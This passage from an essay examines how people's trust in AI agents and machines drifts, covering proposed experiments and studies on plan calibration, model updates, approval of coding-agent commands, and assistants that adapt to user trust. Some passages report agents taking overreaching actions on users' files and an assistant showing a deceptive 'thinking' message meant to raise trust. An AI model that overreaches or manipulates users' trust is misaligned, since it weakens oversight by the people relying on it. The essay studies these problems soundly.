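Nguyen realised how much trust in other drivers there had been only after the accident destroyed it. An experimenter can do something similar on a smaller scale by making a reliable machine fail without warning late in the session. In Frost Hollow, the co-agent could give no signal before one gust. A person who was still counting would leave the warm patch anyway, but one who relied on the co-agent for the timing would still be there when the wind came.

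An unexpected loss of heat may be the most direct test of whether someone has kept a backup. Nguyen treats feeling betrayed as a sign of trust, arguing that people who rely on something hesitantly are only disappointed when it fails. What people say in the seconds after the wind hits them could therefore reveal more about their trust than a rating an hour later, although almost anyone would be annoyed to lose heat unexpectedly.

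The test works properly only once per person, because people who have been let down may start watching for the next failure. Researchers would therefore need many participants and could not follow changes in one person's trust. A missed error is also ambiguous, because complacency can make busy people overlook a failure regardless of how much they trust the machine.

A harmless oddity is a gentler test, and researchers can repeat it. A cue that comes half a second earlier than usual barely affects the person, but it gives them a reason to wonder about the co-agent. If they press the clock button before the next gust, they were ready to question it. If they carry on as before, they may have noticed the change and dismissed it, as Nguyen does with the uneven slab, or they may not have noticed it at all. Asking some people afterwards whether they noticed would help distinguish the two cases.

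### Combining the measures

No single measure can identify trust that people no longer think about, but several together might. An experiment could use the Frost Hollow clearing, with a gust every 20 seconds in a 20-minute trial, for 60 gusts in total. The co-agent would start untrained. People would have the clock button throughout and a second task that paid a little money.

For the first 40 gusts, the researchers would record how checking and time on the second task changed, and would add a few early cues towards the end. They would then close the second task for five gusts and reopen it. At gust 53, the co-agent would give no cue. After the trial, all participants would rate how much they had trusted the co-agent just before the missing cue.

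| Measure | Trust held but not attended to | Trust the person still thinks about | Reliance caused by a busy mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock checks with the second task open | Few | Some | Few |
| Clock checks with the second task closed | Few | Some | Many |
| Checks after a slightly early cue | No increase | An increase | No increase while busy |
| Missing cue at gust 53 | Stays in the patch | Often leaves in time | Stays in the patch |
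| Trust rating at the end | High | High | Low or middling |

The five gusts without a second task are the most important part, because until then a trusting person and a busy one may behave the same way. Once the second task is gone, the busy person has attention to spare and should start checking again, as people did in the complacency research when monitoring was their only job, while the trusting person's mind should wander. A low rating from someone who never checked would be harder to interpret, especially because they would give it after the co-agent had failed.

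The same experiment could help decide between the two readings of trust. Just after gust 50, the researchers would ask half the people how much they trust the next cue. If trust is a quiet belief, answering should make little difference to what people do next. If trust consists of not questioning, the people who answered should check the clock more than the others during the next two gusts, and more of them should leave in time when the cue fails to come. The researchers would need roughly 42 people in each half to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 40 per cent in the share who stay in the patch.

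Even a small or brief effect would be useful to know about. If checking rose after the question but returned to normal one gust later, researchers could ask for ratings between trials with little risk. If the effect lasted, many of the trust curves in this field would describe people who hadn't settled into trust because researchers had asked them about it.

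## Whether early reliance stays matched to what the machine can do

Someone who has come to trust a machine may keep relying on it after the reasons for that trust no longer hold. The tasks may get harder, the machine may change, or the person may stop checking and miss evidence that would correct their opinion. All of this can happen with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or command line.

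### When the early tasks were easier

People often try out a new machine on simple tasks. Suppose an agent gets 95 per cent of simple tasks right and 70 per cent of difficult ones. Its user counts successes and failures as in the Beta model, starting from a belief of 0.7 with the weight of ten rounds. After 20 simple tasks with 19 successes, the user's belief is 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87. If the next 20 tasks are difficult and the agent gets 14 right, the belief falls to 0.80, which is still ten percentage points above the agent's success rate on difficult tasks.

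The user could keep a separate estimate for difficult tasks, but only if they can tell when the agent is likely to fail. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people are bad at judging this. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or repaying a credit card. The agent, which ran on the language model GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

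The researchers judged three of the original plans to be good and three to be flawed. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, 75 to 97 per cent of people had calibrated trust when the original plan was good, but only 3 to 27 per cent did when it was flawed. The average was about 50 per cent in all four groups, the same as if people had trusted every plan.

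This measure is imperfect because a plan's quality did not always determine the result. Without any human involvement, the flawed credit card plan worked 78 per cent of the time, while a good plan for a trip to Japan worked only 6 per cent of the time. The clearest failure was a currency exchange task, in which the plan combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. This plan never worked in the two groups that could not edit it, yet 89 and 80 per cent of people in those groups trusted it.

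Taking part in planning or execution did not improve people's calibration, and it made the work more demanding and people less confident. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made all three good plans worse on average. Stepping in during execution helped more. Among people who could not edit the plan, it raised the success rate for the Japan trip from 6 to 23 per cent.

He and colleagues shuffled the tasks, so they did not test whether an easy start leads people to trust later plans too much. Newer agents also make far fewer mistakes than one based on GPT-3.5. But the flawed plans looked as tidy as the good ones, so a person who had started with the good ones would have had little warning that later ones were flawed.

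### When the machine changes

An update that makes a machine more accurate can also make its user's decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If elderly patients are a tenth of the total, the new version could be wrong about a fifth of them, and the doctor would have no reason to check its predictions.

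To test this, the researchers made a game in which people sorted objects on an assembly line with help from an AI assistant. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The assistant was right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent for some players.

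The payments show how much a change in the pattern can cost. Suppose a player has learned to accept everything except blue squares, which make up 20 per cent of the objects. After the update, the assistant is wrong about 15 per cent of objects, none of them blue squares. If the player carries on as before, the average earnings per object are:

before the update: 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents

after the update: 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

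In the experiment, players whose assistant began making new kinds of mistakes did worse than players whose assistant never changed, because they had to learn the pattern again. Players did better after an update that only removed old mistakes. All the players found out after every object whether the assistant had been right. A doctor who has to wait a month to learn whether a patient came back would take much longer to adjust.

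Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what users already know:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

They trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new version performed better every time, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 per cent. Compatibility is probably higher for most real updates, which seldom involve 25 times as much data.

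They propose penalizing the new version during training for getting cases wrong that the old version got right. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, though they tested it on data and not with users. When compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* suggests explaining to users how the model has changed.

A machine that learns during use is updated constantly, but these changes don't harm the user as long as they remove old mistakes without adding new ones. When the machine forgets something, however, it starts to fail at tasks the user has come to rely on it for. This may be why people who taught a robot to recognise objects lost trust in it only when it forgot some of them.

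### When people stop checking

A person who follows a machine's advice without checking it may never see its mistakes. Coding agents, which write and run software, can be used to study this because many of them ask permission before running a command. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents.

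Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

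The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even allowing for both points, testers who refused only one dangerous command in twenty were hardly checking them.

People can be careful about an agent's results but not about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to be the main reason.

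People may approve requests without reading them for reasons other than trust. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session, which fits the effort view.

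Checking also becomes harder for people who have stopped doing the work themselves. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) struggled to fix even simple problems in code they had not written, partly because there was so much of it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

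Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder considered the rise in interruptions small, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions could become more common even if people were watching less closely. A user who is asked to approve each command can refuse a bad one, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent provided missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

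The figures therefore show a different kind of oversight, but not whether it is as good. Judging that would require knowing how many serious mistakes each kind of user misses. Interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when an action cannot be undone, because the damage may come before the user reacts. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8 per cent of the actions in a separate sample from software other developers had built on its models.

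In that software, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has many steps, but people are then checking less where mistakes are probably more likely.

### Following the same people for longer

The Claude Code figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session. Studies that follow the same people avoid this problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews that 400 people made of code written by AI agents over seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written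 code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards all code.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because people who had only grown more trusting would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. That argument is weak, because it makes sense to inspect a reliable agent's code less, and code with fewer problems needs fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Reliance clearly grew, but it may have grown no faster than the agents improved.

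Trust can also grow when people get little evidence of whether the machine is right. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the models used personal information about the participant. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people thought the model was more than personalisation did. People can seldom tell within five days whether advice about a strained friendship was good, so familiarity may explain much of the change. But everyone used a model, so we can't tell how ratings would have changed without one.

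Other evidence suggests that people do not simply check less over time. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 software engineers twice, six months apart, and found a modest shift from creating code towards verifying it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people questioned three times came to see AI as more reliable, but their trust varied more between uses. Both studies rely on self-reports, which can be wrong. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified everything, yet they accepted the model's summaries uncritically.

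### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

One remedy is for the machine to encourage doubt when people trust it a lot and give stronger reasons for its advice when they trust it little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

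Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then had the assistant change its behaviour at ratings below 5 or above 8. At low trust it explained why its answer might be right, and at high trust it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The ranges below cover the different tasks and assistants:

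| Change to the assistant | Mistake it targeted | Reduction in that mistake | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Rejecting correct advice | 13–31% | 10–19% |
| Reasons for doubt at high trust | Accepting wrong advice | 10–23% | 8–20% |

These figures apply only to moments of low or high trust when the person and the AI initially disagreed. Showing the explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes did harm. In another test with a real language model, combining both changes raised accuracy at such moments from 58.4 to 67.8 per cent.

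The groups were small, with 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors. People also had to wait 15 seconds when they saw a supporting explanation, so some of its benefit may have come from the wait. An explanation can itself change trust, so the people with low trust in one group may have differed from those with low trust in another.

The larger limitation is that the assistant knew how much people trusted it only because they rated their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of the interaction, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at 0.25 to 0.51. None scored above 0.5 out of a perfect 1 at detecting low or high trust. A method would score 0.5 if it caught half of the high-trust moments and half of the moments it flagged were not high-trust.

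Asking people to rate their trust may be less harmful than the previous section suggests, because the researchers found that reporting trust did not affect reliance. But few people would want to rate their coding agent after every command.

### What remedies cost

Most remedies for over-reliance slow people down. A ten-second pause before the final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but the same pause would add many minutes of waiting to a session with hundreds of approvals. Companies have tried to save people's attention for the actions that matter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent requires confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks.

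Having people write rules in advance can make oversight worse, although it would save time. In the first 94 responses analysed in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the share of the agent's overreaching actions that were blocked was 25 percentage points lower when users wrote their own rules than when they reviewed each action. Only 16 of these people wrote rules, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points. The people who reviewed each action let through 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Anthropic's testers did much worse, perhaps because each of them saw only one such action instead of seven.

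*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. Working without the agent would help people keep the skills they need to check its work, but it would also lose some of the time the agent saves.

A machine that adapts to its user's trust also influences that trust, because it controls when the user sees reasons for or against its advice. One method Srinivasan and Thomason tested was a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, when it was doing no extra reasoning. This small deception was meant to raise people's opinion of the advice, but it did not work. The researchers warn against using such methods to manipulate people and recommend telling users when an assistant is modelling their trust. A company that profits from heavy use would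 have a reason to keep the explanations that increase reliance and drop the ones that reduce it.

### When checking less is the right response

Checking a reliable machine as often as an unreliable one wastes time. On average, a check is worth making only if:

chance of a mistake × chance of catching it × damage > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth about 17 cents, and one command in 1,000 would do $1,000 of damage. A perfect check saves $1 per command on average, so it is worth making. A check that catches only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands saves about 14 cents, which is less than the developer's time is worth. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, even a perfect check saves only 10 cents. But if each mistake by this more reliable agent would do $100,000 of damage, a perfect check saves $10.

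People may be relying on agents too little. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth, with no jump at each new model, and concludes that its models can handle more independence than people give them. In Lee and See's terms, this would be low temporal specificity, with trust lagging behind an improving machine. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. However, the company has a commercial interest in people giving its agent more freedom.

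Assistants that adapt to a user's trust can give warnings when the trust is justified. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, a trust rating of 9 out of 10 triggered a warning, and the simulated AI was right 64 or 71 per cent of the time. If an assistant were right 99 per cent of the time, the same warnings would mostly make people doubt good advice. The researchers suggest comparing trust with the assistant's actual reliability.

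The calculation above also leaves out what a person learns from a check, which is a reason to keep making some checks even when the calculation counts them as not worthwhile. Suppose a developer thoroughly checks one action in 20, chosen at random, and an update raises the agent's error rate from 1 to 10 per cent. The developer would find a mistake after about ten checks on average, or 200 actions. Someone who had stopped checking would find out only when a mistake did noticeable damage.
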